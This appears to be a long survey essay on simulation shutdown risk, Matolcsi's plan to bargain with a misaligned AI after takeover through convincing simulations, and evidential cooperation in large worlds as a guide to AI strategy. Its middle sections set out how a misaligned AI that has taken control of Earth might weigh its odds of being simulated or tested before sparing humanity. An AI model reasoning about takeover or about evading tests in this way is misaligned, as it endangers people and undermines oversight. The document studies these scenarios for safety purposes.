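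In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) treats simulation shutdown as a neglected risk that weakens the case for longtermism whether or not anyone can reduce it. For example, a constant 0.1% chance of shutdown each year would leave a simulated civilization with a thousand more years on average. Saad also argues that an apparently empty sky should raise our estimate of the risk. It would be reassuring if many advanced civilizations had already run huge computations in our universe without causing a shutdown, but an empty sky suggests that few or none have.

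His list includes the opposite case, in which people deliberately provoke a shutdown to escape something worse. He calls this a long shot and warns that acting too soon could itself be a catastrophic moral error. Other risks come from simulations we might run ourselves. Researchers, companies or entertainers could create vast numbers of suffering minds, on purpose or without realizing it, and someone could use simulated suffering as a threat. Simulations could also reduce risk by letting researchers study how civilizations collapse and recover.

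If technological progress continues, Saad thinks it more than 90% likely that people will run thousands of large social simulations within a century. These would each model at least tens of thousands of interacting minds, most of which need not be conscious. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible and, if they do, about a 75% chance that people will run them in large numbers. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 45% chance that people will run many such simulations. He also estimates a 40% chance, if conscious simulations become feasible, that people will run them at scale without believing that anyone inside is conscious. On these estimates, the moral danger of accidentally creating conscious minds is far less speculative than the danger of shutdown, and it doesn't depend on whether we are simulated.

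### When the AI has to wonder

A misaligned AI that has just taken control of the Earth could also wonder whether its world is real. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called it "anthropic capture" when an AI changes its behavior because it thinks it might be in a simulation whose makers would reward or punish it. This would work even if nobody had built the simulation, as long as the AI took the possibility seriously and had some idea of what the simulators wanted.

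In a 2007 post to the SL4 message board, Rolf Nelson proposed a way to deter rogue AIs. If people eventually built an aligned superintelligence, they would use it to simulate rogue AIs and treat each one according to how it had treated its humans. An AI that won a real takeover would then have to consider that it might be simulated. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites Nelson's proposal as the earliest version its author could find.

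Matolcsi turns the threat into an offer. Suppose humanity, or a civilization like it, succeeds at alignment and spreads through space. It spends a small part of its resources simulating societies that are about to build a powerful AI, convincingly enough to fool an AI just capable of taking over the world. When a misaligned AI takes over in one of these simulations, the simulators watch whether it prevents anyone from building a rival, otherwise leaves people alone, and alters its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes smart enough to test whether its world is real. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets; otherwise, it can expect at most a server to run on.

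The stock example of a mind with goals that humans don't care about is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Let *p* be its credence that it is in one of these simulations. By sparing the Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. It should therefore comply if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the reward were a thousand planets, a credence of 0.1% would be enough. An AI that mainly wanted to survive would have even more reason to comply, since one extra planet would hardly help it and a shutdown would be a disaster.

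The AI may have to give up much more than one planet. The fastest way to launch spacecraft might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, and a slower launch puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi estimates that the AI would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable resources from a year's delay, even allowing for aliens who get to some places first. He thinks survivors could give it several times that much in return.

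The bargain protects people on Earth, but the AI keeps the rest of the reachable universe, so nearly all of the 10^24 future lives are still lost. The survivors also give up more planets than they save, and Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad deal for anyone who simply adds up welfare. He still supports the bargain because he doesn't want his friends and their children killed. He lists several ways it could fail even if the reasoning is sound. The AI may ignore speculative arguments of this kind, as many shrewd people do. It may kill billions during the takeover, because a better chance of winning the universe is worth more to it than any deduction from its reward. Or it may want things that no decent simulator would give it.

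Creating such worlds would also raise ethical problems. Matolcsi would like the simulated humans to be unconscious, or to be played by actors from outside. A conscious person could then rule out being one of them, but the AI watching her couldn't tell whether she was. The simulated AIs might have to be conscious, so he insists that even those that refuse the offer should end up glad to exist. If many civilizations simulated conscious humans instead, they would raise Tomasik's *k*, because they would be simulating exactly our period. They would also be running the kind of simulation that Greene thinks could get a civilization shut down.

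### The dispute with Soares

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, had already argued against simpler versions of the idea. According to Matolcsi, Soares saw no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans, since they might equally reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well. Matolcsi replies that an AI at this moment in history would naturally ask who might want to simulate it, and that the descendants of a successful humanity are among the most likely candidates. He published his plan partly so that a future AI could read it as evidence that those descendants would run such simulations.

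The two also disagreed about threats. Soares argued that a rational AI would ignore anyone who simulated it to punish it, since giving in to threats invites more of them. Matolcsi agrees that threatening an AI would be wrong and perhaps useless, but says his plan avoids the problem because the AI never ends up worse off for having been simulated.

In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Lucius Bushnaq raised another objection, that a victorious AI could run simulations too. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of succeeding and would run a million simulations if it did. An AI that wins in the other 99% of cases could also run a million, in which AIs pursue their goals without penalty. A young AI would then be 99% confident that it was not in one of humanity's simulations. Ten planets would be too few to persuade it, and humanity would have to offer more than 99. Bushnaq concludes that what humanity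 can get from an AI depends on humanity's chance of winning and how much it would give in return if it won, and not on the number of simulations.

Matolcsi accepts this for an ideally rational AI, but he doubts that the first AI to take over will be one, and a less sophisticated AI might be swayed by sheer numbers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the resources offered to the AI could be large enough anyway. He guesses that about a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources would be enough to keep humans alive. He also thinks evolved species probably control a large share of the universe and would often give up something to prevent extinctions.

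Soares's main objection in the same discussion is that there would be too few survivors to offer much in trade. A person can give alignment a 20% chance of success without believing that it succeeds in 20% of the branches of a many-worlds universe. She may be unsure how hard the problem is, and it is equally hard in every branch. If success required 75 quantum coin flips to all go our way, the branches that succeed would have only 1/2^75 of the total weight, or about one part in 4 × 10^22. Even if they gave up everything they owned, they would struggle to buy back a single star.

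Matolcsi answers that the payers could have split from us long ago, or could be another civilization much like ours. Soares replies that such payers would also have far more lost civilizations to rescue, and so fewer resources for each. Greenblatt offers a way to test the extreme figure of 1/2^75. One quantum event decades ago could have decided whether a particular researcher was born. If her work lowers the risk of takeover by even one in 10 billion, that event changed the odds by vastly more than 1/2^75 would allow. Soares concedes that, given 50 years, 75 lucky events could very likely change the outcome, but he doubts that they could in the final stretch, when the people who are about to die already exist.

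Two other commenters on Matolcsi's post doubt that anyone can promise the payment. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory, compares such a promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, would commit only to thinking carefully about the plan once humanity has survived, because bargains with agents we can never contact could go badly wrong.

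After a private discussion about a possible bet, Soares dropped part of his case, the claim that distant simulators could not guess accurately enough what a doomed world and its AI would be like. Matolcsi persuaded him that they might not have to guess, because they could look for an alien species in their own region that was about to build a misaligned AI and use that species as their sample. Soares now accepts that an AI should take such offers if the simulations are convincing, but he still thinks it would be hard to fool a superintelligence with an invented world.

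Soares and Matolcsi still disagree about how to describe the prospect. Soares thinks it fair to say that AI will kill us all, with a caveat about exotic cases in which aliens trade for stored copies of our minds. Matolcsi thinks the argument is a strong reason not to put the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80%. Their exchange gives some reason to expect survivors after an AI takeover, but no reliable estimate of how many or how likely, because nobody knows who would trade with the first AI to take over or how that AI would reason. Experiments on current systems that suspect they are being tested give only indirect evidence about its reasoning.

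Even if the bargain works, it gives people little reason to change what they do now. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the exchange took place, describes the possible bargain as a multiplier on humanity's success. Only worlds that solve alignment have anything to offer the others, so raising the chance of solving it also raises how much humanity can offer.

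## Cooperation with agents we can never contact

Matolcsi's proposed bargain works only if someone watches what the AI does and rewards it accordingly. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) involves no such monitoring or reward. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld developed the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), starting from a game that Douglas Hofstadter tried out on his friends in 1983. In Oesterheld's simplified version, twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. Answering C earns each of the other nineteen $2, while answering D earns the person who chose it $5. Each person therefore gets $5 if everyone answers D and $38 if everyone answers C.

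As in the twin prisoner's dilemma, a follower of CDT answers D. A follower of EDT may answer C if she also learns from the letter that Hofstadter picked these twenty people because they think alike about such puzzles. Answering C loses her $5, which she makes up if her choice raises the number of C's she expects from the others by more than two and a half, or about 13 percentage points for each of the nineteen. With only one other player, no correlation would be strong enough at these payoffs, because that player's C is worth only $2 to her. With more players, a weaker correlation with each of them is enough.

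### From twenty people to a large world

Oesterheld thinks this reasoning rarely matters on Earth, where relatively few people are involved and they can usually reward or punish one another. He applies it to civilizations in parts of the universe that can never affect each other. For the argument to work, some of their inhabitants must think about such choices much as we do, though in a big enough universe a tiny share would be enough. They must also want different things, or there would be nothing to trade. Oesterheld expects that they do, because a theory of rational choice covers how to pursue goals, not which goals to have.

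The agents must also care about what happens outside their own region. Oesterheld imagines an alien species that thinks about Newcomb's problem even more readily than we do, but cares only about its own members. Those members could not exist under our physics, so nothing we do could benefit the species.

Finally, both sides must be able to gain from a compromise. Suppose a queen wants only paperclips, a king in another universe wants only staples, and each has a hundred tons of steel. Any steel that one of them uses for the other's goal is unavailable for their own, so neither gains. Oesterheld contrasts this with someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can reduce it by 1 more unit, or she can create a flourishing society that agents with other values would rate at 100. Elsewhere, someone who cares about art has filled her world with it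 and ignored a great deal of misery that she could easily relieve. If each helps with what the other values, both get more of what they want. If they reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps too.

### Why nobody has to check

People usually cooperate with those who may notice and respond, but in ECL the benefit comes from the similarity between the agents, so the recipient need never find out. Oesterheld illustrates this with a long line of people, each of whom can give $5 to the next person or keep $2. Nobody can repay the person who gave to them, but if they all reason alike and don't know their places in the line, each should give, because someone who gives can expect that the person before her gave too. It can therefore make sense to help civilizations that could never help us. Pretending to cooperate is pointless, since a pretender should expect her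 counterparts to be pretending as well.

Information can even do harm. If the people in the line know their places, the first person has no predecessor whose choice could benefit her, so she keeps her $2. The second works this out and keeps hers, and so on down the line. Similarly, someone who already has reliable information about what the others chose learns little more about their choices from her own. Oesterheld's remedy is "updatelessness", acting on the policy you would have committed to before you learned the information.

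Acausal trade is another way to cooperate without contact. Each party predicts the other, typically by simulating it or reading its source code, and cooperates only if it predicts that the other will. But each party must also predict the other's prediction of it, and so on forever. Researchers have shown that programs with access to each other's code can sometimes avoid this loop. Oesterheld regards ECL as a special case of acausal trade in which the parties' similarity directly correlates their decisions, so that humans could take part, whereas acausal trade usually comes up only in discussions of superintelligent AI.

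Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sees no principled distinction between the two. To take part in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), we have to ask what a similar but not identical mind would do in a similar but not identical situation, given what we do, while that mind asks the same about us. Neither party needs to send a message or simulate the other in detail, but each has to reason about the other's reasoning. ECL is easiest to justify between near-copies in identical situations, but they have the least need to trade.

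### A worked example

Suppose an altruist can spend some resources on her own values or on a compromise among many agents' values, and that the compromise costs her values 1 unit. By choosing it, she makes each of *N* correlated agents with other values more likely, by δ, to compromise too. Each one that does so gives her values *h* units. But she also makes each of *M* correlated agents who share her values more likely to compromise, by ε, and each of those costs her values another unit. EDT favors the compromise if

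*N*δ*h* > 1 + *M*ε.

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) counts only the 1 and refuses. Let *N* be a billion, *M* a million, and *h* a hundredth of a unit. *h* is small because agents who compromise spread their help over many different values.

| δ (other values) | ε (same values) | Gain | Loss | EDT favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1,000,000 | 100,001 | compromise |
| 2% | 10% | 200,000 | 100,001 | compromise |
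| 1% | 10% | 100,000 | 100,001 | her own values |
| 0.0002% | 0.001% | 20 | 11 | compromise |
| 0.000002% | 0.00001% | 0.2 | 1.1 | her own values |

The case fails in the third row, where δ is still 1%, but it succeeds in the fourth, where both correlations are a thousand or more times weaker. The result in these rows depends on how δ compares with ε. With these numbers, the loss from the compromise exceeds the gain once like-minded agents are ten times as closely correlated with her as the others are. In the last row, the correlations are so weak that the single unit she gives up herself determines the result. In a universe with a million times as many agents of both kinds, the compromise would succeed, with a gain of 200,000 and a loss of 100,001.

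A large enough world can therefore compensate for correlations that are weak with all agents, but not for correlations that are much weaker with agents who have different values than with agents who share ours. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. It seems likely that the correlation with agents who share our values (ε) is larger than the correlation with agents who don't (δ), since minds similar enough to ours to reason as we do will often want what we want.

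### Agreeing on a compromise without talking

The example takes the compromise as given, but the agents have to arrive at the same or nearly the same one without discussing it. Treutlein models this as a bargaining problem. In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's goals. Alice's utility is the number of units spent on her goals. Bob's utility has diminishing returns, and he gets √(2*x*) from each person who spends *x* units on his goals. When each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. If each spends 2 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, she gets 11 and he gets 4.

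Both also gain if each spends any other amount between 1.25 and 2.5 units on Bob, with Alice preferring the low end and Bob the high end. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Here, each would spend about 1.85 units on Bob, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.8. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by 100 would multiply every product by 100 and leave the choice the same, so the two people's utilities don't need to be compared on a common scale. Nobody in ECL bargains, but Treutlein suggests that distant agents might independently settle on this solution because it stands out.

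Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities. Treutlein proves that they must do this to reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone worse off. Choosing the weights is hard. If one cooperator slightly favored their own values, that would be evidence that everyone else does the same, and some of the gains from cooperation would be lost. Giving all values equal weight doesn't work either. In a compromise between a millionaire and a beggar, the millionaire would devote half her resources to the beggar's wishes and get little in return, so she would have no reason to join.

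The weights therefore have to reflect how many agents hold each set of values, how much power those agents have, and how willing they are to cooperate. If a common value system counted only once, an agent who knew that another with her values had already joined might gain nothing by joining too. We can give zero weight to agents who would never cooperate for this kind of reason, because excluding them gives no cooperator reason to fear being excluded herself. Oesterheld warns against excluding anyone else, such as civilizations too weak to repay us, since that would be evidence that stronger civilizations exclude us.

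We have seen only one civilization, and we don't know what values guide the agents who control most of the resources elsewhere, or whether those agents are evolved species or their AIs. Oesterheld thinks that evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution provide at least weak evidence about what other cooperators want. But small mistakes about their values could matter. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a future built on every human value except our dislike of boredom might consist of one perfect experience repeated until the end of time. Oesterheld answers that we don't need to serve any particular species. An attempt that narrowly misses one group's values will probably serve another's if the values of evolved agents lie close together, but it may serve nobody if those values form small, isolated clusters.

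### What beliefs about others do to the gains

In the fuller version of Treutlein's model, agents don't know who else is out there, so each assigns probabilities to the others' "types", meaning their values and circumstances. A compromise benefits an agent if what it gains from the help of other types is greater than what it loses when agents of its own type compromise, with both weighted by the probabilities of those types. This is the inequality from the worked example, with probabilities instead of head counts.

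The gains can shrink quickly as those probabilities fall. Suppose there are two types with equal resources, and the benefit of spending on either type's values grows with the square root of the amount spent. If each type thinks that half of the others are of the other type, each gives away half its resources and ends up 41% better off. If each thinks that only a quarter are, each gives away a tenth and gains only 5%, because agents have less reason to give and expect fewer others to give to them. The decline is slower with logarithmic returns. Both types may reasonably think that they are in the majority, since each type's own existence is some evidence that its type is common.

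Treutlein also has to represent the dependence between agents' choices, because if their choices were independent, each agent would pursue only its own values. He uses "dependency equilibria", a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In such an equilibrium, the players share a joint probability distribution over everyone's choices, and each player's choice is the best one given what it implies about the others' choices. Treutlein proves that any outcome that makes everyone better off than they would be without cooperation can be such an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation can therefore be rational for everyone by EDT's standard, but so can many different compromises. The proof doesn't show how the choices of real agents depend on each other, and Treutlein leaves aside how anyone could find out.

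Treutlein also leaves open which outcome to assume if there is no agreement. Everyone might pursue their own values, or do whatever would strengthen their bargaining position, including making threats. A group might also do better by leaving the general compromise and forming its own. Treutlein shows that if agents' contributions simply add up, there is always some compromise that no group would want to leave, provided that the group expects outsiders to respond in the way that is worst for it. If outsiders would instead go back to pursuing their own values, there may be no such compromise, because cooperation between two agents can harm a third. He assumes a finite number of agents, although he thinks that the most likely kind of world large enough for ECL is an infinite one.

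### The causal objection

A follower of CDT accepts that her choice may be evidence about distant agents but denies that this gives her a reason to act. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT recommends, and 20% would take only one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

One common argument against EDT concerns medical cases. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to chew gum and also causes deadly throat abscesses, while chewing gum offers some protection against them. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of those who chew die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. People should chew, but chewing is a sign of having the gene, so EDT seems to recommend not chewing. Oesterheld replies that someone who decides by thinking about the study learns little about her genes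 from her decision, because the gene presumably works through a craving and not through an interest in decision theory. In ECL, the correlation comes from the reasoning itself, so thinking about the correlation doesn't remove it in the same way.

He grants that no experiment could settle the dispute. If someone cooperates with an exact copy and wins money, a follower of CDT will point out that the copy was going to cooperate anyway and that defecting would have won more. Followers of CDT do have a reason to commit to cooperating with copies made of them later, since the commitment would cause those copies to cooperate. But that reason doesn't extend to aliens who were never copied from us. Anyone certain of CDT can therefore reject ECL. Someone unsure which theory is right might still follow EDT because much more is at stake if EDT is true, an argument known as the evidentialist's wager.

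### Weak correlations and subjective ones

Even followers of EDT may doubt that they are correlated with anyone except near-copies. Hofstadter chose friends whom he expected to see the point of his game, and 14 of the 20 defected. The six who cooperated often had other reasons, and one had tossed a coin. Oesterheld also cites an experiment by Shafir and Tversky, in which people defected 97% of the time when told the other player had defected and 84% when told the other had cooperated, but only 63% when told nothing. One would expect this pattern if people treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's, though the usual explanation is that they are being irrational. Oesterheld leans towards the view that few people have strong intuitions of this kind.

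His main reply is that weak correlations can matter if there are enough agents. Suppose that 99.99% of agents are not correlated with us at all, but a billion of the rest each become 1% more likely to cooperate if we do. We can then expect 10 million additional cooperators. He distinguishes this from gambling on a tiny chance of a huge payoff. If each ball in a box of a million has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Similarly, if we have many small and mostly independent chances of influencing someone, we will almost certainly influence many.

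Some of the correlations could be negative, so that our cooperation makes certain agents less likely to cooperate. Oesterheld shows that negative correlations can't dominate in a large group, because if A always does the opposite of B and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

None of this shows that the correlation extends to agents with different values. Oesterheld points out that Yudkowsky and Tomasik both reject purely causal reasoning but have very different values. But both are humans who have read many of the same arguments, so they are weak evidence about aliens.

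The correlations may also be partly subjective. Oesterheld says that they make sense only as degrees of belief. If two identical programs gave the same answer a thousand times in a row, there would be no variation in the data and so no statistical correlation between them. An agent's decision depends instead on what she believes about the other's choice, given each choice she might make. But she makes only one choice, so her beliefs about the alternatives can never be tested. Similarly, a mathematician can look for a proof that a theorem is true, but can't check whether it would still have been true if the second digit of π had been 9.

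Two agents could therefore agree about everything they can check and still disagree about how their choices are linked. Suppose Alice decides against committing to cooperate because she thinks Bob would respond badly, when in fact he would have cooperated too. She never finds out, so she may repeat the mistake. Agents who meet repeatedly could learn by occasionally trying something at random, though they would risk disrupting an arrangement that already works. The rewards of cooperation might also favor agents who judge such links well. Distant civilizations can't learn about each other this way because they never observe each other's choices.

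Some estimates are still better than others. It would be hard to defend the belief that an exact copy of you in an identical room will do the opposite of what you do. But estimates are more open to dispute when the two agents are less alike, and ECL depends on agents who are different enough from us to want other things. With the numbers in the worked example, one careful person could put δ at 2% and favor the compromise, while another could put it at 0.5% and reject it. No observation would show which of them was wrong.

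## Whether such cooperation can guide AI strategy

Someone can accept the reasoning behind ECL and still not know what to do differently. In *Implications of ECL*, Lukas Finnveden (2023) lists every implication he thinks could plausibly matter. He writes for people with what he calls universe-wide values. If their choices affected enough distant worlds, they would care more about those effects than about any nearby ones. A person can also hold such values alongside more ordinary ones.

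Finnveden isn't confident in any single claim. He stresses two changes to present priorities: altruists with different values should help each other more, and people should probably care more about how AI from Earth would treat alien civilizations. He calls several other implications minor and merely raises the rest.

### Other people's values

Some longtermists focus on bringing about a flourishing future ("upside-focused"), and others on preventing future suffering ("downside-focused"). If an upside-focused donor turns down a project that would seriously set back downside-focused aims, her choice is evidence that distant downside-focused donors turn down projects that would seriously set back hers. Finnveden recommends that both groups avoid such projects, take good opportunities to help each other, and choose their work based more on their skills and less on their values. He thinks the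 argument is more robust here because people in both groups on Earth have already thought about ECL in similar ways.

Finnveden guesses that his choices give at least 10% as much evidence about the choices of people who don't share his values as about the choices of people who do. At exactly 10%, if the two groups are equally large and have similar opportunities, the donor should help people who don't share her values whenever they would gain more than ten times what she gives up. At 1%, they would have to gain more than a hundred times what she gives up.

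He arrives at this figure by weighing two considerations. The argument for helping is nearly the same whichever values you start from, so your response to it should be evidence about both groups. But you may learn most about people who are especially like you, and sharing your values may be part of what makes them like you.

The same reasoning applies to struggles over whose values will shape the future. Suppose supporters of factions A and B can either fight for influence or work to prevent a catastrophe that both fear. If a supporter of A chooses prevention, her faction loses a little influence on Earth. But her choice is also evidence that supporters of B on distant planets make the same choice, which gives A more influence there. Finnveden accepts this argument but sees little use for it, because to him the rivalries that could matter most, between AI companies or between the United States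 and China, don't seem to be mainly about universe-wide values.

He has thought least about a possible reason to focus more on suffering. Some people believe that a good future requires many complicated, specifically human things, while any suffering already makes a future bad. If they are right, far more aliens may share our concern about suffering than our idea of a good life. If, for illustration, ten times as many agents shared the concern but correlated with us half as strongly on average, work against suffering would be worth five times as much as before.

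### Aliens and extinction

If humanity died out without leaving an AI behind, aliens might settle some of the space we would have used. ECL gives us a reason to count this as a partial benefit. If aliens would use a share *s* of that space, and their values deserve a weight *w* relative to ours, the loss from extinction shrinks by a fraction *w* × *s*.

Finnveden would be surprised if *w* were more than a half, so he thinks that preventing extinction keeps at least half its value even if aliens would use everything. He once estimated *s* at about two thirds, which rises to roughly 90% if there is also a two-thirds chance that intelligence would evolve again on Earth. Preventing extinction would then lose 45% of its value if *w* were a half, and 90% only if alien values counted as much as our own.

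A similar argument applies to AI takeover. A misaligned AI would at least satisfy its own values, and distant AIs might share them. Finnveden thinks this too would remove less than half the value of preventing a takeover, because we may be unable to infer anything about AIs' choices from our own, and the AI that takes over may not care about distant worlds. These adjustments barely affect the foundation's choice between pandemic prevention and AI safety. If each option loses at most half its value, the 5,000 to 1 advantage of AI safety stays between 2,500 to 1 and 10,000 to 1.

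Finnveden considers it more important to influence what AI does to other civilizations if it does spread from Earth. It might meet some of them in space, and its choices might also matter to civilizations it can never meet. He favors work that makes AIs more inclined to look for arrangements that benefit both sides. His best guess is that ECL multiplies the value of this work by 1.5 to 10. That estimate assumes that we already care a little about what aliens want. It also isn't enough to compare this work with alignment, since ten times a small value may still be small.

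In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Nguyen and Aldred reach the same practical conclusion. They want future AI systems from Earth, aligned or not, to cooperate with other value systems. They argue that we don't need to know exactly who else takes part in ECL, since a generally cooperative AI would probably benefit many different values.

A misaligned AI that accepted ECL might also treat humanity better, for example by leaving us a solar system instead of killing us. Unlike Matolcsi's bargain, this wouldn't require anyone to fool the AI with a simulation. But some distant agents would have to value preserving young civilizations like ours more than other uses of those resources.

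### Cooperating with AI systems themselves

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives a general reason to cooperate with early AIs. In some universes, agents with different values from ours may be in power, and their early AIs may happen to want what we want. If we cooperate with our early AIs, that is evidence that those agents cooperate with theirs, which would benefit our values.

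This reason applies no matter how our AIs behave, so it isn't specifically a reason to make deals with them. The commenter also doubts that it shows why we should keep our promises. Breaking a promise to an early AI would be evidence that other civilizations break theirs, but this would be bad news only if keeping promises across universes made early AIs more likely to trade. A simpler reason to keep our promises is that an AI has little to gain from a deal if it expects us to break it.

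Finnveden also considers influencing what an AI would want if alignment failed, so that it would at least pursue something that distant misaligned AIs approved of. He doesn't endorse any particular change to how people build AI. He is unsure whether ECL gives us any reason to benefit those distant AIs, because their minds and circumstances probably differ from ours more than those of evolved aliens do. Even if it does, he finds it very hard to tell which changes would help and which would do harm. He doesn't think the idea significantly reduces the value of alignment work.

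### Whether the work can wait

Finnveden would leave most questions about ECL to later generations, who will know more about other civilizations' values and will have to decide how to use the resources of space. He makes an exception for irreversible mistakes. People or AIs might rush into commitments to gain a bargaining advantage, at the risk of a worse outcome for everyone. They might also learn too much too early, because a follower of EDT can influence only what she doesn't yet know. He suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent.

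Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, argue for acting sooner. They think we should try hard to ensure powerful AI systems from Earth take part in ECL, and describe three ways we could lose the chance. We might build a misaligned AI. The people who control an obedient AI might not want it to consider ECL. Or we might give an AI our values without making sure it avoids grave errors when it starts to reason about such unfamiliar questions.

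Their argument is strongest if early views about decision theory persist. If every sufficiently intelligent AI would eventually reach the same conclusions about ECL, most of the urgency disappears. They add that some commitments might work only if we make them early, because our influence on distant agents may shrink over time. They also acknowledge that work on ECL might reduce the chance of solving alignment.

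On their account, a genuine attempt to make our AIs cooperate has value even if it fails. By trying, we join the class of civilizations that make such attempts, and all of them benefit when some succeed. A superficial attempt would be evidence that similar civilizations also make only superficial attempts.

Wei Dai replied that the obvious way to make AI systems follow ECL is to give them a decision theory that recommends it, but that decision theory has too many open problems for this. He thinks researchers are unlikely to solve them soon enough for anyone to trust a human-chosen theory with such important decisions. He would rather make AI philosophically competent and let it work out decision theory itself before it decides whether and how to take part in ECL. Nguyen agreed with much of this and admitted to not being fully committed to the work partly because the existing ideas for it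 weren't exciting.

Wei Dai's plan could fail if early training gives an AI a view that it is later unwilling to reconsider. In *Acausal safety*, a research funding proposal on Manifund, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen argue that an AI inclined towards CDT would prefer successors that reason similarly, so greater intelligence might not change its approach. The AI might also persuade people of its view, as most know little about decision theory. They expect most reinforcement learning with several agents to produce behavior like CDT's, and they think AI companies might encourage this behavior, either unknowingly or to make their systems easier to control.

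They want AI systems and people to reflect carefully before anyone locks in a decision theory, which fits Wei Dai's advice. But they also want to reduce what they call spurious tendencies towards CDT, and a follower of CDT wouldn't consider them spurious. In their least controversial example, which doesn't involve distant worlds, an AI that advises many people could ask whether its advice would still be good if all its copies gave it.

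Thomas Larsen, who helped fund the project, thought it very promising. His main concern was that the team might make no progress, or that any progress might do harm. The project raised $80,050. Nguyen later reported that the team had focused on measuring and improving how well language models reason about questions with no accessible right answer, such as those in philosophy. It had built a dataset for this and was developing an AI to critique arguments. This work is closer to what Wei Dai recommended than to teaching AI systems to follow ECL.

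### Whether correlations follow values

ECL can change what we do only if our choices are evidence about the choices of agents with different values. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that this evidence is strong enough, at least for humans and early AIs, and probably for advanced superintelligences as well. He sketches a model of decision-making in which we should plausibly expect agents' choices to correlate much more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't.

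People's values could affect how they judge the argument for ECL. Suppose a donor who cares about aliens accepts it partly because its conclusion appeals to her. Her acceptance is then evidence about others who would welcome the conclusion, but much weaker evidence about those who would dislike it.

In the worked example, a billion agents have other values and a million share the altruist's own. If her choice had a correlation of 0.1% with those of the first group and 10% with those of the second, cooperating would bring a gain of 10,000 and a loss of 100,001. A larger world with the same mix wouldn't make cooperating worthwhile. The altruist should then do what she would have done without ECL, even if EDT is correct. If the same is true of early AIs, persuading them to accept ECL would do little for anyone whose values differ from theirs.

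Finnveden had considered this possibility when he chose his figure of 10%. He and DiGiovanni disagree about how large one ratio is.

In a 2023 essay, Jim Buhler argues that ECL is right in theory but shouldn't change which causes people work on. He thinks a person should switch causes because of ECL only if she has good evidence that she has many correlated counterparts with different values, that she can find out what those values are and how common each one is, and that she knows which actions would serve the resulting compromise better than pursuing her own goals. Otherwise she will probably make sacrifices and get nothing in return.

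Buhler mainly doubts whether she could find out what her counterparts value. Oesterheld looked for clues in what cooperators across the universe are likely to want, but Buhler argues that her counterparts are not a representative sample of those cooperators. For their choices to correlate, agents need compatible decision theories, similar ways of processing information, and compatible evidence. Buhler thinks agents usually meet these conditions because they have a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, which would also have shaped their values. He compares them to two animals that look and behave exactly alike, which probably have a common ancestor.

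Buhler adds that the correlations are fragile. The same person may react differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presents it. Predicting her counterparts' values might require simulations so detailed that running them would use more resources than she could gain from cooperating.

Fragility alone doesn't defeat ECL, because if moods weaken all of an agent's correlations equally, a large enough world can compensate. The argument from common origins is more damaging because it implies that she is much less correlated with agents who have other values than with agents who share hers.

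Buhler supports that argument by noting that a person's choice after lunch is more likely to be linked to her own choice before lunch than to a random distant cooperator's. That is plausible for any single pair, but ECL relies on many weak correlations. Buhler leaves these out because, for simplicity, he treats two agents' decisions as either linked or not. He later called DiGiovanni's version of the case better and warned that his own essay doesn't necessarily reflect his current views.

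Nguyen and Aldred concede that agents with different options may find it hard to settle on the same compromise, and they know of unpublished work arguing that this makes ECL irrelevant. They suggest that agents could instead make one abstract commitment, to do their best for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. Agents in very different circumstances might all find this commitment natural. One commenter called the suggestion a huge crux and was not convinced. Even if everyone faces the same choice, agents with different values may decide differently.

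The Manifund proposal assumes that cooperation with distant agents is valuable and gives no estimate of how strongly agents with different values correlate. Some of the research on ECL began at the Center on Long-Term Risk, but the topic is not currently one of the center's priorities, according to its *Overview* of the research. DiGiovanni, who works there, thinks his critique basically holds up but doesn't consider it very important compared with other questions.

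The critics' doubts are most serious for recommendations about aliens and distant AIs, whose values we can only guess. They are less serious for cooperation between upside- and downside-focused altruists, who can ask each other what they want. There are also ordinary reasons for that recommendation and for several of the others.

| Recommendation | What it needs from ECL or its defenders | Do ordinary reasons already support it? |
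|---|---|---|
| Upside- and downside-focused altruists help each other | Choices correlate between people with different values | Yes, through direct trade and better use of skills |
| Compete less over whose values win | The same | Partly, because such contests waste resources |
| Focus more on suffering | Aliens share this concern more often than our idea of a good future | Only for people who already give suffering priority |
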